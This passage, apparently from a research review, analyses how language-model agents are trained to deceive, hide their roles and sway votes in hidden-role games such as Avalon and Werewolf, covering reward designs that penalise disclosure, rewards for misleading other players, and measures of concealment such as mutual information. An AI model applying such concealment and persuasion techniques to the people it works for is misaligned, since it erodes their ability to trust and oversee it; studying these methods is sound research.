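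Light and colleagues don't record how the shortest Merlin guide was produced, so the advice to cast doubt subtly could come from a seed or from an earlier revision. The additions they do document are modest. One is a question about which player the agent feels most aligned with, which is close to a question in the sample. Another, about inconsistent voting, largely repeats two questions already in the guide. The revised guides in their three examples have eight or nine questions, although the prompt limits them to six, and no revision removes anything.

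The Assassin guide differs more from the sample. Its first question is about hidden knowledge, and the next is an instruction to challenge the knowledgeable player gently, so that they either prove their innocence or give away more clues. The Assassin is then supposed to agree with an influential player to look less suspicious while steering the discussion. This is sensible advice for finding Merlin without being noticed, and it is more specific than anything in the sample.

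In Strategist, people supplied the worksheet format, the practice of drafting statements for particular listeners, and the permission to lie. The loop worked out some of the tactics and selected among different wordings. Light and colleagues therefore overstate the agent's role when they write in their slides that it learns a step-by-step process for crafting deceptive statements "all by itself".

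The sample worksheet starts with who suspects the speaker, while the Merlin guides start with whom the speaker suspects. The printed Merlin guides also lack a useful question about which Evil player may have recognised Merlin, although whether Evil recognises him decides half of his score. Other researchers have agents write down such beliefs. In *AVCORP*, one player, the Investigator, records how strongly he suspects each of the others and what he believes about them. For the most suspicious players, he adds a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes. These notes accompany what he says and whom he names as Evil.

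The Werewolf agents in *Beyond What to Say* (2026) also write private thoughts before they speak. Some are quick reactions, in fewer than 15 words, to a particular remark by another player, whereas a worksheet has the same questions whatever the last speaker said. The agents can look up their earlier thoughts, but the current conversation takes priority when the two conflict.

### Listeners that copy the example

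The method's main weakness is that language models supply the score. GPT-3.5 plays both the speaker and the listeners, so the loop may select speech that works only on GPT-3.5.

A feedback example from Light and colleagues shows how unreliable this feedback can be. Player 0 is Merlin, Player 3 is a Servant and Player 4 is the Assassin. The Assassin's analysis of the discussion repeats the sample answer in its prompt almost word for word. It names Players 3 and 4 as the Evil pair, although Player 3 is Good. It also concludes that Player 2 is much more likely than before to be Merlin, when Player 2 is almost certainly the Assassin's partner. The real Merlin got a rating of 0, meaning no change, but this rating doesn't measure how well he spoke.

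The Servant's analysis also borrows from a sample answer. The Servant lowers its suspicion of Players 1 and 2 because they stressed unity, then raises its suspicion of Player 4 for stressing unity too much. The model that draws lessons from the feedback makes another error when it summarizes this example. It reports that Player 2's chance of being Merlin fell significantly, but the Assassin had said it rose significantly.

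A stronger listener would avoid such obvious mistakes, and the loop would need no changes to use one. But a stronger listener would have biases too, and hundreds of trials against the same model give the loop many chances to fit the guides to them. One check that needs little compute would be to rescore the finished guides with listeners from a different model family. If a guide's score fell sharply, the loop had fitted that guide to the original listener.

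### Tree search over coded statements

Another way to make speech searchable is to translate it into a small set of statement types. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. The program translates everything a player says into statements with a speaker, a predicate and a target. Two of the seven predicates are "support" and "suspect", and the other five each accuse the target of having a particular role. For example, "I don't trust Diana, and Bob seems fine" becomes one statement that the speaker suspects Diana and another that the speaker supports Bob.

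A small neural network reads the coded conversation and predicts how strongly each player suspects every other player of being a werewolf. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained it first on games between language-model agents and then on games between people, so its training, unlike that of Strategist's raters, taught it something about human listeners. In games with people, it also uses facial expressions and tone of voice, after other models have classified each as one of eight emotions.

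Before the agent speaks, MCTS builds its turn one piece at a time. It chooses a pair of emotions for face and voice, then up to three statements, and then scores the finished turn:

reward = −(the sum of the other players' predicted suspicion of the agent)

If the four other players would suspect the agent with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 25% and 15%, the reward is the negative of their sum, −0.70, so a turn that lowers the sum scores better. After 500 simulations, the agent chooses the best turn found, and a language model puts it into words.

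With five players, the agent can make 35 different statements. Sequences of up to three statements, combined with 64 pairs of emotions, give about 2.8 million possible turns, so 500 simulations cover less than 0.02% of them. The search is feasible because a small network scores each turn in one pass. However, it gives a convincing accusation and a clumsy one the same score if both have the same code. It also stops at the end of the agent's own turn, so it leaves out the other players' replies.

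Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report that MultiMind outperformed other agents in simulations and in games with people. Its objective would not suit Merlin, because a Merlin who minimised only the suspicion that he was Evil might speak so accurately that the Assassin recognised him. To play Merlin, the network would also have to predict each Evil player's belief about who Merlin is. The planner could then use the smaller of two scores, as Strategist does. Even when MultiMind plays a villager, its reward includes nothing for getting a real werewolf voted out.

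### Training speech on the next player's reply

Some of the same researchers later went back to full sentences in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The paper models each turn as a Stackelberg competition, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The speaker is the leader, and the next player to speak is the follower.

A large language model drafts the speech. It also writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that the speaker would not. Player 1 might want Player 2 to agree that Player 3 is suspicious, and might not want Player 2 to call the accusation baseless. A smaller model, the *Refiner*, then rewrites the draft. During training, a separate model that stands in for the next player calculates how likely each reply would be after the rewritten speech:

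reward = sum of log P(wanted reply) − sum of log P(unwanted reply)

With just one wanted reply and one unwanted reply, the reward is log 2, or 0.69, if a speech makes the wanted reply twice as likely as the unwanted one, and log 6, or 1.79, if it makes it six times as likely. The Refiner produces eight versions of each draft, and training makes the better ones more likely. Zhang, Ye and colleagues took the training material from 4,000 speaking turns per game of self-play.

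In the next experiment, agents drawn at random from a pool that included Strategist played 500 games of Avalon. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Agent | Wins as Good | Wins as Evil | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which reasons briefly before acting | 70.5% | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| ReCon, which also considers other players' perspectives | 73.2% | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| The agent of Lan and colleagues | 71.8% | 25.0% | 53.0% |
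| Strategist | 77.6% | 27.0% | 57.4% |
| ReAct with the Refiner | 73.1% | 30.9% | 56.4% |
| Strategist with the Refiner | 78.5% | 35.2% | 61.3% |

The Refiner helped mostly when agents played Evil. It raised ReAct's win rate as Evil by 15 percentage points and Strategist's by 8, but raised neither agent's win rate as Good by as much as 3. The overall figures imply three Good and two Evil players per game, so each agent played Evil roughly 170 times. If these results were independent, the gain would be about three standard errors for ReAct and one and a half for Strategist. Combining Strategist's planned moves with the Refiner's trained speech looks promising, but the advantage over Strategist alone could be luck.

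The Evil players in this pool also seem to have been weak. Good won about 74% of the games on average, but it would win at most two-thirds against an Assassin who guesses blindly. If these games ended with the usual guess at who Merlin is, the Assassins did worse than chance. Merlin was in little danger from them, which may be one reason better speech hardly helped Good.

In a separate test, every player on a team used the same agent, and the opposing team used ReAct, with 50 games per setting. Adding the Refiner to ReAct raised its win rate as Evil from 16% to 50% and left its win rate as Good at 72%. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also trained one version only to encourage wanted replies from the next player, which won 42% of its games as Evil, and another only to prevent unwanted replies, which won 20%, so most of the benefit came from encouraging wanted replies.

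They also tried the Refiner on drafts from models whose games were not in its training data. With GPT-5, Strategist's win rate as Evil rose from 38% to 50%, and its win rate as Good fell from 84% to 82%. ReAct's win rate as Evil rose only from 16% to 20%. With 50 games per figure, none of these changes is larger than two standard errors.

The Refiner has the same weakness as Strategist's guides, since a language model judges every speech during training. However, Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested it with people. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents. On average, people cast 1.58 votes per game against a ReAct agent and 1.08 against one with the Refiner. For the strongest of the other agents, the figure fell from 0.54 to 0.39 with the Refiner. The results have no error margins, and they combine werewolves who avoided detection with villagers who looked innocent.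 Still, they suggest that at least part of what the Refiner learned from a model's predicted replies works on people.

The reward depends only on the next speaker's response, which suits Werewolf better than it suits Merlin. If a Servant speaks after Merlin, the Refiner is rewarded for winning that Servant's agreement and isn't penalised if the Assassin, two seats away, works out that the speaker is Merlin. Training also made the speeches longer, which gives the Assassin more clues when Merlin speaks. Zhang, Ye and colleagues think the Refiner added rhetorical detail to earn more reward, and they suggest penalising length in future versions.

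## Training model weights on repeated games

Training changed the Refiner's weights, but the reward covered only one speech and the likely reply. Researchers can also train a model on whole games and reward it for winning. This reward reflects consequences that appear several quests later, such as the Assassin recognising Merlin, but it makes it much harder to tell which of a player's many responses led to the result.

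### From a finished game to an update

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues call one game, from the deal to the final result, a *rollout*. For every turn, their program records the player's hidden role, the prompt, the model's response, the move extracted from that response, and the public state of the game. The prompt contains the rules, the player's private information, and the public history so far. The update uses only responses from the seats controlled by the model being trained.

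The training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The program plays a group of games from the same or a similar starting point and compares their rewards:

advantage = (this game's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model plays Alice, who is Merlin, in four games from the same deal, with Diana as the Minion and Eve as the Assassin. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Alice wins one of the four games, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

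| Game | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice hints carefully, three quests succeed, and Eve wrongly names Bob | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Alice hints just as carefully, three quests succeed, and Eve names her by luck | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Alice announces that Diana and Eve are Evil, three quests succeed, and Eve names her | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Alice says nothing useful and three quests fail | 0 | −0.58 |

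Training makes Alice's responses in game 1 more likely and her responses in the other three games less likely.

Two limits keep the model from changing too much at once. *Clipping* stops an update from pushing a response further once its probability has changed by a set proportion. Wu and colleagues set this at 15% for Avalon, so a response that had a probability of 20% gets no further push once it reaches 23%. The second limit is a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself, which helps it keep writing fluent text and valid moves.

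### Why one result says little about any sentence

All of Alice's responses in a game get the same advantage, so in game 1 a pointless remark gets as much credit as the hint that kept Diana off a quest. In game 2, her careful hints get the same penalty as her reckless announcement in game 3.

If one remark raised Good's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, the program would need nearly 800 games with the remark and nearly 800 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. The Refiner hardly has this problem, because Zhang, Ye and colleagues reward each speech separately.

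When every game in a group has the same result, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. About 35% of groups of four have uniform results if the model wins 23% of its games, and 81% do if it wins 5%.

GRPO doesn't use a *critic*, a second network that estimates the chance of winning at each point in the game. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a critic for Avalon would have to predict how several other players will behave. *Planning without Search* (2025) instead trains a very small value network for Avalon to guide a language model's reasoning. The model considers whether its plan will succeed, identifies a likely reason for failure and revises the plan. In one example, Merlin first intends to propose the same team again. In the revised plan, he acts more confused and lets Player 0 lead the discussion, because Player 4 suspects him.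 The example shows how the method could help Merlin hide, but it isn't a measured result.

### Rewarding only the win

Zhang and colleagues first trained a model in one seat, giving it different roles on both sides and a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. Pretrained language models filled the other seats and did not change during training.

In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 at the start of training to about 0.39 at the end. The average over the whole run was about 0.25, so the reward stayed near its starting value for most of training. The final figure could reflect a late improvement or a lucky batch of games.

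Neither figure is high, since the average win rate across all seats in a five-player game is at least 40%. If Zhang and colleagues used five players and dealt the roles evenly, their model started well below that minimum and ended close to it.

Results in other games were uneven too. In Secret Hitler, where elections and laws provide regular public evidence, the reward averaged about 0.61 over the run. In Werewolf, the reward reached 0.88 and then fell to 0.38.

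In another experiment, the model played a single Avalon role throughout training. Only the Assassin improved steadily. Results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion remained noisy, so the experiment provides no evidence that rewarding wins taught Merlin to hide his identity.

The Assassin's task suits this kind of reward. Whenever Good completes three quests, the result depends on which player the Assassin names as Merlin, and a group of games from the same deal shows which name was right. The reward is therefore strongly tied to one short response. A Servant, by contrast, influences the game through many votes and speeches, most of which make little difference.

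The Assassin's responses also became much shorter, often just a brief agreement during discussions and votes, as it concentrated its effort on the final guess. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to better identification of Merlin, though a quiet Assassin might also be harder to detect.

### Rewarding reading and influence separately

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the reward for winning with rewards for two narrower skills. In the *social reading* task, the model predicts each player's side from part of an Avalon game. In the *social influence* task, it makes one public statement before the players vote on a team.

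The influence task deals with the credit problem by having the other players vote twice, once without seeing the statement and once after reading it. Suppose Alice wants the group to approve a team. Two of the four other players would vote for it without her statement, and three do after reading it. Her reward depends mainly on whether the final result is the one she wanted, with an extra amount for the vote she changed. Later events in the game don't affect the reward.

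| Model | Reading accuracy early in training | Reading accuracy late in training | Rise in how often the vote went as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 78% | 21.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 71% | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 70% | 10.6 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 58% | 69% | 18.1 points |
| DeepSeek-7B | No final result | No final result | 16.3 points |

Zhang and colleagues say the DeepSeek curve for Avalon reading is a placeholder until a stable run is complete. In early runs, changes to the reward improved detection of Evil players but reduced accuracy on Good ones, or the reverse.

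With five players, the baseline for reading accuracy is 60%, because a model that calls everybody Good is right that often. All four models with results started within 5 points of this baseline and ended clearly above it.

Training also helped Qwen2.5-7B use evidence that built up during a game. Before training, its accuracy fell from 58% on the first quest to 48% on the second and 41% on the third, so more information seemed to make it less accurate. After training, its accuracy on those quests was 71%, 85% and 80%.

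A reward for finding Evil players can also make a model name too many players as Evil. In *AVCORP*, a detector reads human games that each have exactly two Evil players. Before training, the detector named an average of 0.70 players per round. After GRPO with the original rewards, one version named between 2.57 and 3.12.

The influence results show that a model can learn to change votes, but only those of other language models and only with one statement at a time. The reward also doesn't account for what the statement gives away. Merlin gets the same reward for winning approval of a team whether he reveals that he knows who is Evil or stays hidden.

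In a similar experiment with One Night Werewolf, each model played a Minion trying to direct votes away from the werewolf and towards a player of its choice. Training raised the share of other players' votes that went to the chosen player by 2.1 to 28.7 points, depending on the model. The models therefore also learned to mislead other players, though less reliably than they learned to win approval for a team.

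Persuasion can do harm when the persuader is wrong. Zhang and colleagues prompted the Good players in Werewolf to plan how to influence the others, without changing the model's weights. This lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%. When the players also had to write down their beliefs about who was a werewolf, the win rate rose to 34%.

### Training a whole side with a combined reward

For full games, Zhang and colleagues put the model in every seat on one side. The players share weights, but each receives only the private information for its own role. Each game therefore provides training data from several points of view.

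The reward adds three scores and subtracts two penalties, each with its own weight:

reward = λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × useful events − λ₄ × invalid output − λ₅ × disclosure

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reading | How accurately the players identify hidden roles or sides when the program asks |
| Influence | How often later votes, approvals or accusations move in the direction a speaker intended |
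| Useful events | Steps towards winning, such as choosing a favourable team or protecting a teammate |
| Invalid output | Responses that the program cannot turn into a legal move |
| Disclosure | Revealing private information in public, such as knowledge of who is on which team |

When the model has to name a set of players, its reading score is an F1 score, which combines the share of its accusations that are right with the share of Evil players it finds. If Charlie names Bob and Eve when Diana and Eve are Evil, both shares and the F1 score are one half.

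Zhang and colleagues left winning out of the reward because including it had made training unstable. They used the win rate only to check progress.

The disclosure penalty directly rewards a form of concealment. The published formula doesn't give numerical values for the weights, so the example below uses invented ones to show what the penalty can do. It uses Alice's four games again, weights reading, influence and disclosure at 0.5 each, and ignores the other two terms. As Merlin, Alice already knows who is Evil, so her reading score is always 1.

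| Game | Influence | Disclosure | Reward without the penalty | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: careful hints, Eve names Bob | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.33 | 0.90 | +0.98 |
| 2: careful hints, Eve names Alice | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.33 | 0.90 | +0.98 |
| 3: open announcement | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.50 | −1.26 |
| 4: nothing useful | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.67 | 0.60 | −0.70 |

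The careful hints in game 2 now get the same credit as those in game 1, which is the main benefit of this kind of reward. The disclosure penalty gives the game with Alice's announcement the lowest reward. Without the penalty, that game would earn the most, because everyone follows her advice and the Assassin's guess doesn't reduce her reward.

If Merlins trained this way stop announcing what they know, the cause could therefore be the penalty on announcements rather than the games they lost by announcing. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with and without the penalty. The penalty also covers only open disclosure, so a Merlin who gives suspiciously accurate hints is not penalised, even if Eve identifies him from them.

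With the combined reward, the win rate in Avalon rose from near zero to about 65–75%, reading scores reached about 0.85–0.90, and influence scores came close to 1. This improvement is much more convincing than the result of rewarding wins alone, although the two experiments also differ in how many seats the model controlled.

The untrained team's win rate near zero suggests that it was making basic mistakes, because a Good team that ignored Merlin's information but otherwise played optimally could win about 20% of five-player games. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce valid moves and vote sensibly.

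Zhang and colleagues probably trained the Good side in Avalon, though they never say so. They name the Good side for Werewolf but write only "all members of one side" for Avalon. Two details suggest it was Good. They describe the Avalon task as working out hidden team membership, which Evil players know from the start, and reading scores were higher on later quests, when there was more public evidence. The scores aren't conclusive, because an Evil team could also have earned them by identifying Merlin.

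If the agent played Good in five-player games, a 65–75% win rate is close to the 66.7% value that Carminati and colleagues computed, and anything above 66.7% depends on opponents' mistakes. If it played Evil, whose computed value is only 33.3%, the opponents must have been very weak.

The opponents in these experiments were fixed models, so the training used repeated play but not full self-play. An Assassin whose weights never change cannot learn to recognise the hints that a trained Merlin has started to use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if both sides learned, they might escalate against each other or cycle. They tested a trained team against unfamiliar opponents only in Werewolf.

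### Training the player and its skills together

COS-PLAY, the system with a shared bank of written skills, updates its skills and its weights in the same loop. Wu and colleagues start by having GPT-5.4 generate 60 example games of Avalon and training Qwen3-8B to imitate them. The program then repeats these steps:

1. The decision agent plays 20 games, choosing skills from the bank to guide its moves.
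2. The skill-bank agent uses the records of those games to revise the bank.
3. GRPO updates both agents.

After 20 rounds, or 400 games, the Avalon bank contained 16 skills. Each had gone through an average of 6.4 versions, more than the skills for any of the other five games.

Both agents run on the same model, with five *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that the program can switch between. The decision agent has one adapter for choosing skills and one for choosing moves. The skill-bank agent has three, one each for labelling segments, describing a skill's effects and approving changes to the bank.

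Each adapter has its own reward. For a move, it is:

reward = reward from the game + 0.1 × progress on the current skill − cost of switching skills

In Avalon, the reward from the game depends mainly on winning. The second reward term gives earlier feedback. It gives a small bonus when a move produces one of the skill's expected effects, a larger bonus when the move completes them all, and a small penalty when nothing happens. The adapter that chooses skills gets its reward when the agent switches skills. That reward depends on the results while the skill was in use, how quickly they came, whether the expected effects occurred, and whether the skill suited the situation.

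Wu and colleagues tested the system against GPT-5.4 in five-player games. The table gives win rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Role | Qwen3-8B before training | GRPO without skills | COS-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 18.8 ± 18.2 | 37.5 ± 21.4 | 33.3 ± 17.7 |
| Servant | 18.4 ± 12.1 | 15.8 ± 11.5 | 23.3 ± 12.2 |
| All Good | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 22.2 ± 10.9 | 26.9 ± 10.4 |
| Assassin | about 67 | about 58 | 64.3 ± 22.5 |
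| Minion | 42.9 ± 23.0 | 71.4 ± 21.5 | 63.2 ± 20.0 |
| All Evil | 53.8 ± 17.9 | 65.4 ± 17.2 | 63.6 ± 15.6 |
| Overall | 30.0 ± 9.9 | 36.2 ± 10.3 | 39.0 ± 9.4 |

The two Assassin figures without intervals follow from the results for Minions and for all Evil players.

COS-PLAY's win rate was 9 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the gain could be luck. Its lead over GRPO without skills is less than 3 points, which gives no real evidence that the skill bank helped in Avalon. The results for single roles are even less certain. Merlin's apparent improvement, for example, is from 3 wins in 16 games before training to 8 in 24 after.

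COS-PLAY did about as well as some much larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 42% of its games against GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B each won 40%. GPT-5.4's figures are hard to interpret because it won 51.9% of its games as Good and 92.3% as Evil, and these should add up to about 100% if it was playing against itself.

Even a clear gain would provide little evidence about deceptive speech. Wu and colleagues list team proposals, votes, quest cards and the Assassin's guess as Avalon moves, but not speeches, although the agent does read earlier discussion.

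The paper also gives two accounts of the training opponents. The main text says they ran on GPT-5-mini, but an appendix says all the players used the model being trained. The reward in Avalon stayed roughly flat, which the appendix attributes to both sides improving together in self-play. If the opponents were GPT-5-mini, a flat reward would instead suggest that the agent was not getting better at winning.

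### When both sides learn

Self-play causes a further problem for GRPO, because the two sides do not win equally often. Suppose one model fills all five seats in four games and Evil wins three of them. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the average reward over all 20 seats is 0.45, so each winning Evil player is 0.55 above average, even though Evil won most of the games. If the program compares Evil players only with one another, their average is 0.75 and a winner is only 0.25 above it. The Good players who won the remaining game are 0.75 above their own average, so the less common result has a larger effect on training.

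*SPIRAL* uses separate comparisons of this kind to train one model on both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. MARSHAL, which NICS-efc Lab (2026) presents in slides, also separates players by role, and it credits each turn with the sum of the rewards that follow it. This sum is the same for every turn in a game that rewards only the final result, so this method would do little for Avalon unless training also rewarded events during the game.

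Those systems train on two-player games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested self-play with hidden teams. They trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and kept three others, including The Resistance, for testing. The reward depended on the final result, with a penalty for responses the program couldn't parse.

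They compared three training arrangements. In the first, the model learned in one seat while frozen copies of its starting version played its teammates. In the second, it controlled a whole team. Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that did not change, played the opposing team in both. In the third, the model played both teams, and the program calculated advantages separately for each. The trained model from each arrangement then played as a whole team against Gemma in testing.

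| What the model controlled | Win rate in the trained games | Win rate in the other games | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting model) | 56.7% | 39.7% | – |
| One seat | 81.1% after 180 updates | 54.4% after 180 updates | Training remained stable |
| One team | 80.3% after 180 updates | 46.7% after 120 updates | Results in the other games levelled off |
| Both teams | 68.6% after 40 updates | 42.8% after 40 updates | Training collapsed near update 90 |

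Self-play initially reached 68.6% against Gemma, which the model had not played during training. The other two arrangements did about as well at that stage. Self-play then broke down, and the model wrote until it reached the length limit. The same thing happened when He and colleagues restarted the run. Separate advantages for each team were therefore not enough to keep self-play stable.

They conclude that training one seat works best, but its lead in the other games is uncertain. A repeat of the single-seat run reached a win rate of only 38.1% in those games after 180 updates. Ten further runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 45.8%, slightly below the result for training a whole team.

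He and colleagues also found that a reward for winning was enough to improve play, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it unreliable. Both findings can be right. He and colleagues first trained their model to imitate successful players, using 292 winning games. Each of the 180 updates that followed used 36 deals played eight times each, for a total of almost 52,000 games. Comparing games played from the same deal removes some of the luck, and using so many games averages out more of it. However, He and colleagues did not train on Avalon, where the Assassin's guess adds more luck.

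Training longer did not always help. After 180 updates, the model won 52 of its 60 games as the spies in The Resistance and played Fail on 98% of its quests. With five players, even perfect spies can guarantee winning only about 70% of games, so Gemma must have played the resistance side poorly. After 240 updates, the model's win rate in the three games it was trained on had risen to 85.6%, but it won only 27 of the 60 Resistance games and played Fail 60% of the time.

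## Measuring whether repeated play increases concealment

Between 180 and 240 updates, the model that He and colleagues trained began to play Fail much less often as a spy in The Resistance, a game unfamiliar to it. This looks more like confusion than a patient effort to stay hidden, even though playing Fail less often could also be a sign of concealment. The model also won far fewer of those games, and in another unfamiliar game it began making remarks such as "I need to eat some cheese".

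Concealment needs two measurements, because training could raise either one without the other. Its *rate* is how often a player makes a false claim, withholds knowledge or delays sabotage. Its *subtlety* is how little the player's words and actions move observers' beliefs towards the truth. For example, a player who lies constantly but convinces nobody has a high rate and no subtlety.

### Counting how often players conceal

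| Form of concealment | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Speeches in which a player says something they know to be false | The coder has to know what the speaker knew |
| Withheld knowledge | Chances to disclose something useful that the player passes up | An ignorant player is silent too |
| Delayed sabotage | Quests on which an Evil player plays Success | Playing Success can be good or bad strategy |

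Calling Bob Evil is a mistake if the speaker is Charlie, a Servant, but a lie if the speaker is Diana, the Minion, because she knows Bob is Good. To tell such cases apart, He et al. gave a language model every player's role and private information and had it label each speech with any of twelve categories. They did not tell it which version of the trained model had spoken or who won. Every label needed a supporting quotation, and the researchers dropped the 68 of 19,798 labels whose quotation did not appear word for word in the speech. They also checked 40 labels themselves and agreed with all 16 that recorded a white lie or an accusation against a player the speaker knew to be innocent.

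How much deception appears to increase depends on the unit in which it is counted. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used three measures for agents that bid against each other for a contract. After GPT-5 revised its written strategy once, the share of sessions with at least one false claim rose from 94% to 98%, the average number of false claims per session rose from 3.46 to 3.92, and the share of turns containing one rose from 64% to 78%. The share of sessions started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

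Counting only false statements would also miss equivocation. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed the discussions from 1,100 games of Among Us, another hidden-role game. The agents mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

### Measuring what observers learn

Suppose an outsider watches a six-player game with two Evil players, so each player has a one-third chance of being Evil. Evil players approve a certain kind of team 90% of the time, perhaps because it includes one of them, and Good players approve it 50% of the time. When a player approves such a team, the chance that this player is Evil becomes:

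(1/3 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 47%

If Evil players approve only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 37.5%, so an approval barely raises suspicion.

| How often Evil approves | Suspicion after an approval | Suspicion after a rejection | Average suspicion of an Evil player | Information in one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 9% | 44% | 0.125 bits |
| 60% | 37.5% | 29% | 34% | 0.006 bits |

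The last column is the *mutual information* between role and action, which measures how much an action reveals about a role on average. It is zero if every role acts alike. Learning a player's side for certain would take 0.92 bits here, and the change in Evil's voting cuts the information in each vote by a factor of nearly 20. The general formula is:

I(role; action | state) = the average of log₂ [P(action | role, state) ÷ P(action | state)]

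*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) adds the same quantity to an agent's reward, with the agent's goal in place of its role. The agent learns to signal its goal if the quantity's weight is positive and to hide it if the weight is negative.

The word "state" in the formula matters a great deal for Merlin. Suppose Merlin approves every team without Evil players and rejects every other team, while Servants vote by tossing a coin. If half of all teams have no Evil players, Merlin and the Servants both approve 50% of the time. Merlin would look perfectly hidden if we compared only overall approval rates, but the Assassin knows which teams include Evil players and will soon notice that Merlin always votes correctly.

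The calculation also assumes that observers know how each side votes. If Evil players switch to approving 60% of the time while observers still expect 90%, average suspicion of an Evil player drops to 32%, lower than before anyone voted. An agent can therefore seem good at hiding its role because observers' expectations are outdated.

For this reason, it helps to ask real observers for their guesses. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo records of 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents and 28 between people. They removed the roles from the records and had the model name the two Mafia members in each game.

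| | Games between agents | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one Mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the agents deceive better than people. But the gap is 6 points, and its standard error would be about 7 points even if all the records were independent. They are not independent, because each game appears several times, cut off after different days. The agents' messages also averaged 110 words and the people's messages only 6, so the detector was given very different material for the two groups. Still, the method would suit Avalon. An observer who took no part in the game could give a probability for every role after each quest, and the researcher could compare those probabilities with the true roles.

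How often the Assassin identifies Merlin is a simpler measure, and it can be compared with the success rate of blind guessing. But it covers only games in which Good completes three quests, and it depends on the Assassin's skill as much as Merlin's. The same Merlin would look worse at hiding against a trained Assassin, such as the one that spoke little and improved its final guess. The listener ratings that Strategist uses to improve speeches also measure subtlety, but they come from the same model that wrote the speeches.

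### Strategist's games with people

Light and colleagues recruited ten graduate students with experience of Avalon. Each took one randomly assigned role in six-player games, and Strategist agents played the other five. The students won 36.7% of the time (standard error 8.9 points) and the agents 33.3% (6.1 points). The difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true win rates could be equal or far apart.

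The main text reports 30 games, but an appendix reports 40. According to the appendix, each participant played one game with discussion, which took 30 to 40 minutes, and three without, which took about 10 minutes each. Only ten games therefore included discussion. The 30 could be the games without discussion, but Light and colleagues don't say so.

After playing, participants rated the agents on seven qualities from 1 to 6. The agents scored higher than people for concealment and for adapting to how people played, and lower for reasoning, deduction and cooperation. But an experimenter rated the people, so any difference between agents and people could be a difference between raters. The participants also knew that every other player was a program, and they saw mostly silent play. When asked to choose one word from a list to describe how the agents played, they tended to choose "logical" or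 "cautious", although "deceptive" was also on the list.

Light and colleagues also compared how people and agents voted. They count a vote as correct if it approves a team with no Evil players or rejects a team with at least one. How often people approved teams and how often they voted correctly varied a lot by role. The agents' votes varied less by role, and their Merlin voted more randomly. Light and colleagues call this "strategic randomization" and credit it with hiding the agents' identities.

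The rival explanation is that the agents made poor use of the information their roles gave them. Suppose a Servant votes correctly 60% of the time. If Merlin votes correctly 90% of the time, four correct votes in a row are five times as likely to come from Merlin as from a particular Servant. If Merlin votes correctly only 65% of the time, they are 1.4 times as likely. The second Merlin is much harder to identify, even if he votes poorly because he fails to use what he knows rather than to hide it.

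The two explanations make different predictions:

| What to check | If Merlin randomises on purpose | If Merlin uses his knowledge poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that decide whether a team goes | Mostly correct | No better than his other votes |
| Good's win rate | Holds up or improves | Suffers |
| Good's win rate if Merlin loses his private information | Falls clearly | Hardly changes |

Randomness can be good play when it hides Merlin without making the quests more likely to fail, as when the mediator picks a decoy at random in the computed solutions.

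The published win rates favour the second explanation. A six-player game has four winners if Good wins and two if Evil wins. If the two rates cover every seat, they imply almost exactly two winners per game, so Evil won all or nearly all of the 30 games. The human players' 11 wins in 30 games fit this, since with random roles they would have been Evil in about 10. Good must then have lost either on the quests, where Merlin's knowledge should have helped, or because the Assassin identified Merlin at the end. Neither outcome suggests that Merlin both hid well and guided his side.

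This inference is uncertain because the standard error of the agents' win rate fits about 60 results, not the 150 seats they filled, so the win rate may leave out some seats. But the low ratings for deduction also support the inference, though they may be weak evidence, and so does the design of the planner, which gives Merlin little reason to choose a guarded vote.

Light and colleagues could determine whether the randomness was deliberate by separating decisive votes from the rest, or by letting the same agent play Merlin without telling it who is Evil. Even if it was deliberate, the study would not show that self-play had produced it, because participants never played with a version of the agent from before the improvement loop.

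### Repeated games with memory

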